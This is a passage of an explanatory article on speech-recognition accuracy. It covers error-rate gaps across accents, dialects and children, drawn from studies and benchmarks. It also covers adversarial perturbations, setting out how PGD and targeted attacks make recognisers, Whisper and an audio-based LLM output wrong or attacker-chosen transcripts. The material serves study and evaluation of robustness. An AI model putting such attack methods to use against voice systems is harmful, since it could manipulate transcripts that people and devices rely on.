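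A better microphone doesn't help here, and may make things worse. With a cleaner signal the acoustic model can tell the two vowels apart more confidently, so the odds it gives "pin" might rise from 9:1 to 100:1. "Pin" is then favoured by 2:1 even in the full sentence. These numbers are invented, but any recogniser that multiplies the two factors can behave this way. Removing noise recovers information about which sounds a person made, but with an unfamiliar accent that information was already available, and the system has learned the wrong connection between the sounds and the words.

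A language model trained on standard written English gives dialect grammar such as "she be working" a low probability, so the recogniser may output "she'll be working", which changes the meaning. The decoder of a modern system favours familiar phrasing for the same reason.

### A group inside an average

Suppose that 90% of the words in a test come from speakers for whom a system has a WER of 4%, and 10% from a group for whom it has 24%. The overall WER is

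$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 24 = 6\%$$

A competing system with a WER of 7% for everyone would make less than a third as many errors as this system for the smaller group, but would still rank below it.

The ranking depends on how much of the test speech comes from the group. If the group contributes a share *q* of the words, the first system's WER is 4 + 20*q* per cent, which is below 7% only when *q* is below 15%. With *q* at 2%, its overall WER is 4.4%, so its higher error rate on the group adds only 0.4 points. LibriSpeech's "clean" pool was meant to have accents closer to US English, so *q* in test-clean is probably near zero for many groups.

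Average WER can also improve while one group's WER gets worse. Suppose a new version of the system lowers the majority's WER from 4% to 3.5% and raises the group's from 24% to 28%. The overall WER falls from 6% to 5.95%, so a developer who watches only that figure would count the new version as slightly better.

### Five commercial systems in 2020

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) published the best-known measurement of such a gap in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They tested the recognisers that Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft sold at the time on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average WER across the five systems was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The companies have since replaced or updated these systems, so the figures are out of date, but researchers still debate the study's design in later papers.

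The recordings came from two collections of interviews by linguists, one with Black speakers in three places in the eastern United States and one with white speakers in California. Koenecke and colleagues cut out passages of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They matched the two groups by propensity score. They estimated the probability that each passage came from a Black speaker, based on the speaker's age and gender and the passage's length, then paired passages from the two groups with nearly equal probabilities. That left 2,141 passages for each group, 19.8 hours in all, with very similar distributions of age, gender and length.

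All five systems made many more errors on the Black speakers than on the white speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. WER exceeded 50% in 23% of the Black speakers' passages and 1.6% of the white speakers'. Black men had the highest WER, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women.

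To find the cause, the researchers first looked at vocabulary. About 98.7% of the words that the Black speakers used appeared somewhere in the output of Google's system, as did 98.6% of the white speakers' words, so missing words couldn't explain much. They then turned to word order and grammar. They had no access to the companies' language models, so they used public ones and computed perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words a model is choosing between:

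$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where the *x*'s are the *N* words of a passage. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Under GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it averaged 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers, partly because the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words. If anything, their passages should have been easier.

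The researchers also found 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had said the same words, such as "and my mother was a". The average error rate across the five systems was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers, nearly the same ratio as in the full passages. Because the words were the same, the researchers attributed the gap to the acoustic models, and thought the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers.

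The phrase test is good evidence that something in the sound matters a great deal. It can't show that grammar is harmless, because a phrase that both groups used is unlikely to contain grammar peculiar to the dialect. GPT-2's perplexity was much higher for individual dialect phrases than for their standard equivalents, at 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". But such phrases were rare. A linguist coded 150 of the Black speakers' passages, which averaged 47 words, and found an average of 3.5 features of dialect pronunciation and 0.5 of dialect grammar per passage. Dialect grammar may therefore increase errors substantially where it occurs but add little to the average error rate.

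In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang (2020) used more than 100 hours of African American English to test how well Google's recogniser and DeepSpeech, an open system, handle the "be" of "she be working". They controlled for noise and the amount of surrounding context. Both systems did worse on this "be" than on other uses of the word, according to a 2022 literature review, *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*

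### Cassettes and a documentary film

The main objection to the 2020 result concerns the recordings. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) point out that different teams had interviewed the Black speakers with different equipment. If the worst equipment happened to be used where the dialect was strongest, errors caused by bad audio would look like errors caused by the dialect. The paper calls this confounding by provenance.

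Their main case is Princeville, a small, almost entirely Black town in North Carolina, where the interviewers had recorded on cassette tape. Whisper Large V2 had a WER of 56% on short clips from these interviews, and 25% to 27% on clips from two places in Georgia. The researchers then took 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville from a documentary about the town, which a film crew had recorded with professional equipment. Whisper's WER on these utterances was 29.3%.

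This is a clever comparison, but the recordings differ in more than equipment. A film-maker chooses which speakers and passages to keep, and people may speak more carefully to a camera crew. Li and colleagues say that speaking style needs further study. They also found that Princeville's transcripts were the hardest to predict for language models trained on transcripts from the other places, so the town recorded on cassette also had the most distinctive language. Tape doesn't always raise error rates so much, either. On full-length interviews from Washington, DC, Whisper's WER was 22.1% for a taped set and 19.8% for a digital set from a different period.

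The figures that Koenecke and colleagues give for each place are the best guide to how much of their result survives:

| Place | Speakers | Recording | Median WER, % | Dialect features per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | Cassette, 2004 | 38 | 19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | Digital, 2016 | 31 | 8.8 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | Digital, 2016 | 20 | 4.7 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | Digital, 2014 | 18 | – |
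| Humboldt County | 25 white | Digital, 2017 | 15 | – |

Tape may well have inflated the error rate for Princeville, and therefore the 35% average. It can't explain the error rate for Washington, which supplied more than half of the Black speakers and still had a median nearly twice that of the Californian sites. The three places also rank in the same order by error rate as by number of dialect features, though with only three places that could be a coincidence.

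Even the Washington comparison is uncertain, because two digital recordings can differ in microphone and room, and matching the phrases word for word did not remove those differences. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, as Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the gap could be regional. It therefore seems safe to conclude that the 2020 systems served many Black speakers badly, but not that accent or dialect caused the full 16-point gap.

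If too little training audio from a group causes the gap in error rates, adding more should narrow it. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a classifier to pick out recordings in the dialect. Further training on those recordings cut the relative disparity by 38.9%. In a study of recordings of Black and white tutors, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that further training on Black speech reduced the gap without closing it. The transcription errors had also affected software ratings of the tutors' teaching. Black tutors scored higher than white tutors when the software used human transcripts, but not when it used automatic ones.

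Retraining can also make a model much worse on other recordings of the same dialect. Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on clips from the interviews, which lowered its average WER on other interview clips from 34.4% to 27.2% but raised its WER on the documentary from 29.3% to 82.1%. A developer who had tested the new version only on those other interview clips would have thought it better for speakers of the dialect in general.

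### Speakers from one region

A study in Washington State avoids both the regional problem and the worst of the recording problem. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, used high-quality recordings of long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, all of them native speakers of English. Four people from each of four ethnic groups, two men and two women, read words from a list inside the sentence "write ___ today". The researchers ran these through four commercial systems in 2022:

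| System | African American, WER % | ChicanX (Mexican American), WER % | Yakama (a Native American people), WER % | Caucasian American, WER % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Apple | 24 | 24 | 24 | 14 |
| Google | 26 | 21 | 23 | 16 |
| IBM | 21 | 35 | 23 | 21 |
| Mean | 20 | 23 | 21 | 15 |

Since all the speakers read the same kind of material, dialect grammar can't explain the differences. The sentence frame also lacks context that would help the recogniser distinguish words such as "pen" and "pin". Typical errors included "tess" for "test", where the speaker had dropped the final consonant, and "cot" for "caught".

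The paper describes the gaps as consistent across systems, but they range from zero between African American and Caucasian American speakers for IBM to 10 points for Apple and Google. Each group also has only four speakers. If individual error rates within a group have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval around the difference between two groups of that size is at least ±7 points. Narrowing it to ±2 would take about 50 speakers per group. Scott and colleagues still report a statistically significant difference, in the same direction as the earlier work, but the size of each gap is very uncertain.

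The paper names particular vowels as the main cause, but its counts don't support this. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers, and only 13 of them coincided with any of the three features the paper counts in detail. The case for pronunciation in general is much stronger.

### Sixteen systems in four years

Newer systems might close such gaps, since they learn from far more speech. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* on 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, including several versions of Whisper and models from Meta, NVIDIA, Google and Alibaba. They used eight test sets drawn from four collections of accented English that the systems' developers had not used in their own evaluations. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language, and all but one of the sets consist of people reading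 aloud.

For each set, the gap is the WER for the accent with the highest average WER minus the WER for a standard accent (US English in seven sets, southern British in one). Averaged over the 16 systems, it ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers compared with southern English ones, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers compared with Americans reading from *The Little Prince*. It shrank significantly over the four years in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, even the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap had begun to widen again, and with the newest system it was back to its average over the whole period.

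Some of the changes between releases were very large. On one set of short sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points from Whisper Large V2 to MMS, a Meta model released five months later. NVIDIA's Canary transcribed "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say". Whisper Large V2, released more than two and a half years earlier, had transcribed the sentence correctly. On the same sets, later systems sometimes did worse on US English too, but usually by much less.

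Metzger and colleagues argue that developers maintain the performance they measure. The technical reports for these systems describe 61 uses of benchmarks, only 12 of which involve a benchmark designed to cover different accents. Almost any of the benchmarks would reveal a drop in accuracy on US English, but a drop for Nkore speakers would go unnoticed.

That explanation is plausible, but the size of the gaps is less certain. The researchers picked the worst accent in each set after seeing the results. One collection has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds. With only about five speakers per background, the averages are noisy, and the highest of the 21 will be too high even if all the accents are equally hard to recognize. In the one set of spontaneous speech, a single recording of one of the paper's authors represents US English.

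The lack of a trend is even weaker evidence. With 16 systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could miss a moderate decline. The systems also had different purposes. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and users could keep using Whisper after its release. Comparing the best system available at each date would show whether accented speakers can get better transcripts than in 2021, which the gaps from one release to the next don't show. The study does establish that a later release date doesn't guarantee better results for a given accent.

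### Accented English at 2% and at 66%

Two benchmarks from 2026 give very different impressions of how well current systems handle accented English. Tu and colleagues included six accents in GigaSpeechBench, with 10 hours of mostly conversational YouTube speech for each, and ran 15 systems on them:

| Accent | Lowest WER, % | Median, % | Highest, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 7.0 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
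| Filipino | 10.8 | 14.0 | 44.7 |
| Singaporean | 12.4 | 15.9 | 44.2 |
| Chinese | 13.0 | 17.3 | 66.1 |
| Japanese | 15.3 | 24.8 | 72.1 |
| Scottish | 23.7 | 33.9 | 54.2 |

Twelve of the 15 systems had their highest WER on the Scottish recordings, so having English as a first language does not guarantee a low error rate. A system's result for one accent is also a poor predictor of its result for another. For example, Microsoft's Azure service had the highest WER of any system on Indian English (33.0%) but the fifth lowest on Filipino English (13.0%).

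WildASR, the benchmark that changes one factor at a time, also has tests for groups of speakers, and its results for accented English look almost reassuring. Tay and colleagues report these error rates, in characters for Mandarin and in words for English:

| System | Accented English, % | Older English speakers, % | English-speaking children, % | Regional Mandarin, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe V1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 29.3 | 37.9 |
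| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.6 | 1.1 | 29.4 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0.7 | 18.2 | 62.5 |
| Whisper Large V3 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 21.7 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 49.9 |
| Nova 2 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 27.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.8 | 1.5 | 26.7 | 7.5 |

The mean error rate for accented English is 4.3%, compared with 4.1% for the same systems on the benchmark's unaltered read English. But both Whisper Large V3 and GPT-4o Transcribe had higher error rates on the six accents in GigaSpeechBench. Whisper's were between 7.9% and 27.2%, compared with 4.1% on this benchmark, and GPT-4o Transcribe's were between 17.1% and 66.1%, compared with 2.6%.

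Much of that difference probably comes from the material. WildASR's accented clips average 3.5 seconds and were filtered for quality, while GigaSpeechBench keeps background noise, distant microphones and some overlapping talk. GigaSpeechBench also has no matching set of standard English, so the effect of the accent can't be separated from the effect of using YouTube recordings. The best system had a WER of 13.5% on its recordings of older English speakers, higher than the best result for four of the six accents, which hints that the material itself is difficult.

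WildASR shows that current systems can transcribe short, clean clips of many accents well, and GigaSpeechBench shows that they often fail on accented conversation. Neither isolates how much an accent adds to the error rate in conversation, which would require recordings of speakers with different accents in the same setting.

### Regional Mandarin and children

On regional Mandarin, Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 7.5%, while the other six systems had between 37.9% and 62.5%. Tay and colleagues left out varieties such as Cantonese that Mandarin speakers can't understand. They suggest that Qwen2-Audio, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on a wider range of Chinese speech. On accented English, it had the highest error rate of the seven.

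The wording of the prompt can also affect error rates. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded requests for a transcript, its error rate had a standard deviation of 13.7 points on regional Mandarin and at most 0.6 points on the English groups. Part of its 49.9% error rate may therefore be due to the prompt's wording.

Dialects also make scoring harder. Several Chinese dialects have no standard spelling, so two systems can reasonably write the same syllables with different characters. For Min, a group of dialects from south-eastern China, Tu and colleagues used Mandarin translations as the references, so a faithful transcript of the speech could count as full of errors.

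The results for children are the best supported in either benchmark because the two agree. Whisper Large V3 had a WER of 21.7% on English-speaking children in WildASR and 21.2% in GigaSpeechBench, while the best systems had 18.2% and 17.9% respectively. Children have higher voices and less consistent pronunciation, and they hesitate more. WildASR excluded noisy clips, so bad audio is an unlikely explanation there. A system can evidently do very well on adults with many accents and still get about one word in five wrong for a child.

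### What a label covers

A group's error rate depends on which speakers the group includes. In WildASR, "older" English speakers are those aged 50 or over, which helps to explain error rates as low as 0.2%. Its accented English set combines many non-native accents into one figure, so the average could hide a poor result for one of them, and it has no counterpart to GigaSpeechBench's Scottish speakers. Tu and colleagues assigned accents partly from channel descriptions, video titles and comments, which are little help in judging how strong a speaker's accent is.

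The choice of speakers can change the measured gap between groups even when the labels are correct. Koenecke and colleagues would have found a small gap if they had included Black speakers only from Rochester, and a very large one if they had included them only from Princeville. Metzger and colleagues compared Irish and southern English speakers. All their Irish speakers were men, but half of the southern English clips came from women, so some of the gap may be due to gender.

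A regression can adjust for several such differences at once, as *Model based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* proposes. In a simple version, the expected number of errors *E* in a recording of *N* words follows

$$\log E = \log N + \alpha + \beta g + \gamma x + u$$

where *g* is 1 for speakers in the group and 0 for everyone else, *x* is another property such as age or noise level, and *u* is an allowance for each individual speaker. The ratio of the two groups' error rates, with *x* held equal, is then $e^{\beta}$. A ratio of 35 to 19, for example, corresponds to a *β* of about 0.61.

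To separate the effects of race and region, the method needs speakers who differ in one but not the other. In the 2020 interviews, every white speaker lived in California and every Black speaker lived in the East, so *g* would carry the same information as a variable for region, and no regression on those recordings could separate the two effects.

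## Random noise and adversarial perturbations

An attacker can compute a small change to a recording that makes a particular recogniser fail. Researchers call this change an adversarial perturbation. Unlike accents, room acoustics and background noise, it is tailored to that recogniser. An attack is untargeted if it aims for any wrong transcript, and targeted if it aims for one the attacker has chosen. A recogniser can transcribe speech correctly despite loud random noise and still fail on a perturbation with a hundredth of the noise's amplitude.

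### An average and a maximum

A noise test estimates an average. The tester takes many recordings, adds random noise to each and counts the errors over the whole set. An attacker takes one recording *x*, with the correct transcript *y*, and looks for the most harmful addition within a limit:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here *δ* is the perturbation, with one number for each sample of the recording, and *f* is the recogniser. The loss, $\mathcal{L}$, falls as the recogniser gives the correct transcript a higher probability. The limit *ε* (epsilon) is the largest size of *δ* that the attacker allows. If the double bars mean the same as in the SNR formula, this limit sets a minimum SNR. For a minimum of 40 dB, *ε* is a hundredth of the size of *x*.

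The formula uses the loss because WER changes in jumps. Most tiny changes to the audio leave every transcribed word the same, so WER stays the same even if a change brings the model closer to an error. The loss changes smoothly, which helps show whether a small change has had that effect.

Researchers usually search for the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step they compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the samples raises the loss fastest, and move the perturbation slightly in that direction. If the perturbation now exceeds the limit, they shrink it back to the limit (the projection). After a fixed number of steps, the recogniser transcribes the altered recording and the researchers compute WER as usual. Computing the gradient requires full knowledge of the model's weights (white-box access).

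The WER under attack is still an average over recordings, but each recording is scored with the worst perturbation the search found for it instead of a random one.

### A factor of 400

For a very small change, the loss behaves almost like a linear function:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g \cdot \delta = \mathcal{L}(x) + \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

where *g* is the gradient and *θ* (theta) is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. The attacker points the perturbation along the gradient, so that cos *θ* = 1. A random perturbation points anywhere, and in a space of *d* dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. To see how nearly, take a random arrow of length 1. The squares of its *d* components add up to 1 and no component is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The component along the gradient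 is therefore typically about 1/√*d*.

A coin-toss model gives the same result. Suppose that nudging any sample one way raises the loss by one unit and nudging it the other way lowers the loss by one unit. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second contains 160,000 samples, so an attacker who nudges every sample in the direction that raises the loss adds 160,000 units. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, the nudges mostly cancel. The total change is typically around √160,000 = 400 units and is as likely to be a decrease as an increase.

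The ratio is 400, or about 52 dB. Under this approximation, random noise as strong as the speech changes the loss about as much as a computed perturbation at an SNR of 52 dB. The ratio grows with the length of the recording, from about 42 dB for one second to 57 dB for thirty.

Real recognisers aren't linear, so these figures are only a guide. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied how far an input has to move before a classifier assigns it to a different class. For a linear classifier, they proved that the distance in a random direction is about √*d* times the shortest distance, with high probability and up to a constant. The result also holds for a nonlinear classifier if the boundary between the classes is flat enough, and they worked out how much curvature is allowed.

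They also considered an attacker who can use only *m* directions, picked at random. That attacker needs a perturbation √(*d*/*m*) times as large as the worst-case one. With 1% of the directions, the perturbation must be 10 times as large, which for a ten-second recording is still only a fortieth of the size random noise would need. So an attacker needs far less than full control of the waveform.

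On four image-recognition networks, the average results agreed with the formula to within 10%, even when only a hundredth of the directions were used. But Fawzi and colleagues did not run the same systematic check for a single random direction, where the flatness condition is strictest, and none of their networks recognised speech. The factor also depends on how failure is defined. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports a factor of at least 15 for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, although √*d* is 50. It sets the limit at the noise level where 1% of random changes cause an error, which is weaker than the level that typically causes one.

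### Whisper at 0 dB and at 40 dB

The best-known comparison for speech comes from Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. They tested nine versions of Whisper and, as a baseline, a model from SpeechBrain, an open toolkit, that had learned from LibriSpeech. Each model transcribed 75 recordings from test-clean in their original form, with white noise as strong as the speech, and with perturbations computed by PGD for that model. These are the results for the baseline, the five multilingual versions of Whisper and one of the four English-only versions:

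| Model | Parameters, millions | Clean WER, % | White noise at 0 dB, WER % | Attack at 40 dB, WER % | Attack at 35 dB, WER % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Whisper Tiny | 39 | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 103 |
| Whisper Base | 74 | 3.4 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| Whisper Small | 244 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Whisper Small, English-only | 244 | 1.9 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
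| Whisper Medium | 769 | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 |
| Whisper Large | 1,550 | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

Whisper Large's error rate rose from 1.6% on clean speech to 32.6% in white noise and 34.1% under an adversarial attack, although the attack had a hundredth of the noise's amplitude. For six of the nine Whisper models, the error rates in noise and under attack are within three percentage points of each other.

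The sample of 75 test-clean recordings is small, with roughly 1,500 words. A WER of 1.6% is therefore about 24 errors, and the gap between 32.6% and 34.1% is about 20 errors, which could easily be due to chance. The rise from 1.6% to 34.1% is nearly 500 extra errors, too many to be due to chance.

The average test-clean recording lasts about 7.4 seconds, for which the linear approximation gives a gap of 51 dB. The observed gap for Whisper is about 40 dB. The approximation holds for small changes, but noise as loud as the speech is a large change that masks whole consonants. PGD may also have missed the worst perturbation, which would make the observed gap too small.

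The study's most informative comparison is between Whisper Small and the SpeechBrain model, which have similar clean error rates and are not far apart in size. In white noise, Whisper Small had a WER of 52.0% and the SpeechBrain model had 89.1%, a 37-point lead for Whisper. Under attack at 40 dB, its lead was less than two points (61.5% against 63.2%), and at 35 dB it was half a point. Olivier and Raj conclude that training on a huge and varied collection of speech, which helped greatly with noise, did not help against untargeted attacks.

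That conclusion fits the multilingual model better than the English-only one, which beat the baseline by about nine points at both attack levels. The systems also differ in more than their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that data. But even the English-only model's advantage under attack is about a fifth of its advantage in noise. A plausible explanation is that training on varied recordings makes a network less sensitive to sounds that occur in recordings, while the attacker uses perturbations that hardly ever occur in them.

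Larger Whisper models did better under attack, but the difference barely showed in their error rates on clean speech. The error rates of Whisper Small and Whisper Large differ by 0.4 points on clean speech and by 27 points under attack at 40 dB.

Olivier and Raj also ran PGD with a cap on the change to each sample of the waveform, instead of a cap on the perturbation's total energy. With the looser of two caps, Whisper Large had a WER of 49.2%, and four of the smaller Whisper models went above 100%. The two kinds of cap allow different perturbations, so these figures can't be compared directly with those in the table.

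Another of their attacks targeted language detection, a weakness that test-clean can't reveal because it is entirely in English. Multilingual versions of Whisper detect the language before they transcribe. Using 100 recordings in each of seven languages, the researchers computed perturbations at 45 dB that made Whisper Medium detect the wrong language. WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of Whisper's training speech. For well-represented languages such as English and Italian, it rose by 16 to 60 points. The researchers then computed a single perturbation from 70 other recordings and added it unchanged to every test recording, at almost 40 dB. This raised WER by 20 to 40 points in every language.

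### Comparisons at equal strength

In the main Whisper experiment, the noise and the attack did similar harm at very different strengths. Several newer studies instead compare the harm when both have the same strength. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) describes a design that tests white noise, the babble of many voices, a competing speaker and PGD at the same SNRs, from 0 to 40 dB. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) pairs its attacks with random noise under the same limits.

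Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, compared white noise with PGD perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 Large, which has a WER of about 2% on the unaltered test-clean recordings. They altered three seconds of each recording at 20 dB. White noise left the WER within 0.2% of its original value, but PGD raised it to between 11.6% and 17.0%, depending on which three seconds they altered. A test with white noise alone would have suggested that the model was safe at 20 dB.

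Xie and colleagues' own attack uses a trained network and a language model that predicts what the speaker will say next. It reached 35.6%, which was higher than PGD, even though they had included PGD as a ceiling because it had access to the entire recording and their attack had heard only the beginning. They attribute the result to the value of the predicted words. But extra information can't take an attack above the true maximum, so PGD must have stopped well short of it. This may be partly because PGD tries to maximise the loss rather than the number of wrong words.

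An attack result is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, since another perturbation may do more harm. When systems are compared, a recogniser can also look more resistant than it is if PGD works badly on it. In tests by Shah and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 Large lost the least accuracy of nine systems under PGD, and *Hearing the Unspoken* used a model of the same type.

Among those nine systems, the ones that lost the least accuracy in white noise tended to lose the most under attacks on single recordings. The rank correlation is −0.6, which could be due to chance with only nine systems. Parakeet RNN-T had the best result in white noise but the third worst under these attacks. There is little sign in these figures that newer training methods have solved the problem. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), which covers a different type of attack, also takes it as established that robustness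 under natural conditions does not automatically carry over to attacks.

The gap also appears in language models that take audio directly. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes playing adversarial noise from a laptop's loudspeaker alongside LibriSpeech recordings and giving the result to Qwen2-Audio. Random noise of similar strength, played the same way, did much less harm. The comparison uses perplexity instead of WER, so the size of this gap can't be compared with the other results.

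### A transcript of the attacker's choice

Replacing a sentence with gibberish is easier than replacing it with one particular sentence, because many perturbations will do. For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a transcript $y_t$ and looks for a perturbation that makes it as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, y_t)$$

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used adversarial perturbations to attack Lingvo, a Google recogniser that was among the best of its time. They altered 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, aiming to make Lingvo transcribe each one as the text of a different test-clean recording of about the same length. Lingvo produced the target text word for word in all 1,000 cases. On the unaltered recordings, it had transcribed only 58.6%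 of the sentences without an error.

The researchers also wanted the perturbations to be inaudible. Limiting amplitude is a poor way to achieve this because audibility also depends on masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. They therefore estimated the masking threshold, the loudness at which a listener would notice an added sound, for each moment and frequency. They first found a small perturbation that worked, then removed the amplitude limit and adjusted the perturbation until it stayed mostly below the threshold.

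They recruited 80 listeners online to check the result, and removed three who failed control questions:

| Question to the listeners | Unaltered audio | New attack | Earlier attack (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (share answering yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (share answering yes, with an unaltered recording as one of the two) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

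Listeners who heard one recording at a time couldn't reliably tell the attack from ordinary audio. When asked which of two recordings sounded more natural, listeners chose the original over the new attack 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. "Imperceptible" in the title is therefore slightly too strong, though a user of a voice assistant never hears the unaltered version for comparison.

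None of these perturbations worked when played in a simulated room. The researchers then computed new ones that had to work across many simulated rooms, and tested them on 100 recordings in rooms they hadn't used to compute them. The success rate rose to more than 60%, but every listener heard noise. A compromise between working across rooms and being hard to hear succeeded about half the time, and 83% of listeners heard noise in it.

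Targeted attacks have since worked on Whisper as well. Olivier and Raj tried to make each model output one fixed sentence in place of 17 test-clean recordings, and succeeded with between 9 and 17 of them, depending on the model. With so few recordings, 9 out of 17 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%, so the study can't rank the models with any confidence. The multilingual versions seemed harder to attack, and the larger ones needed stronger perturbations. (There is an oddity in the scoring. The researchers say that they counted only attacks above 30 dB as successes, yet the average SNR of the successes on Whisper Large was 26.6 dB.)

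In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) used larger samples. They attacked twelve English recognisers of four designs, including Whisper, all with clean error rates between about 2% and 3%, using 100 recordings per model and a different target for each recording. When they computed and tested the perturbation on the same model with the same number format, the model output the exact target for at least 92 of the 100 recordings, and usually for all 100.

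### Three numbers for one attack

Qin and colleagues reported a WER of 4.47% on clean speech and 0% on the attacked recordings. They scored the attacked recordings against the attacker's sentence, so 0% means that the attack succeeded completely, not that it improved the recogniser. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* uses the same convention, but in the untargeted tests of Whisper, a high WER means that the attack succeeded.

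Even a WER scored against the speaker's real words can mislead. Suppose someone says "leave the front door locked tonight", and two attackers want the transcript to say "unlocked":

| | Output | SNR | WER against the speaker's words | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | leave the front door unlocked tonight | 40 dB | 17% | yes |
| Attack B | sleeve a fond or lock tonight | 5 dB | 83% | no |

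Attack B is five times as strong by WER. But it only garbles the sentence, and the added sound is loud enough for anyone to notice, while attack A changes what the door does. A report of a targeted attack therefore needs to include the success rate, the share of recordings whose output matches the target exactly. A report of any attack needs to include the SNR, because every recogniser fails at a low enough SNR, and that failure shows nothing about attacks in particular. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), a study of attacks on noise-removal software, takes this approach, measuring the attack's success and the audibility of the perturbation separately.

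SNRs from different papers aren't always comparable. Xie and colleagues calculated theirs over only the three seconds they altered. If the recording lasts 12 seconds and is equally loud throughout, an SNR of 20 dB over those three seconds becomes 26 dB over the whole recording. Pizarro and colleagues averaged the ratio over short stretches of audio because they considered this closer to human hearing. Since masking can hide a fairly strong perturbation, a listening test is better evidence of audibility than any SNR.

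### No failures in *n* random tests

A developer might hope to rule out attacks by testing with enough random noise. Suppose a voice-controlled lock goes through *n* independent tests with random recordings and noises and never opens by mistake. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

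$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the lock opens by mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000. The real bound is looser because recordings of the same speaker aren't fully independent. Such a bound is useful for judging ordinary use, and more tests can tighten it.

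A bound on the failure rate from random testing applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the tests, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. If one perturbation in a billion causes a failure, the failure rate under random testing is one in a billion, but an attacker who computes that perturbation succeeds every time.

For the linear approximation, it is possible to work out how unlikely random tests are to come across such a perturbation. The probability that a random direction has at least a share *c* of the worst-case effect is at most

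$$e^{-dc^2/2}$$

With a ten-second recording and *c* = 0.1, this is e⁻⁸⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁴⁷. Testing a billion random noises every second since the Big Bang would give fewer than 10²⁷ attempts. Real recognisers aren't linear, so the true probability will be different, but the gap is too large for any realistic number of random tests to close.

The 3/*n* rule also applies to attack studies. The attack on the SpeechBrain model succeeded on all 17 recordings, which is compatible with a failure rate of about one in six. The attack on Lingvo succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, so its failure rate is below 0.3% by the same rule.

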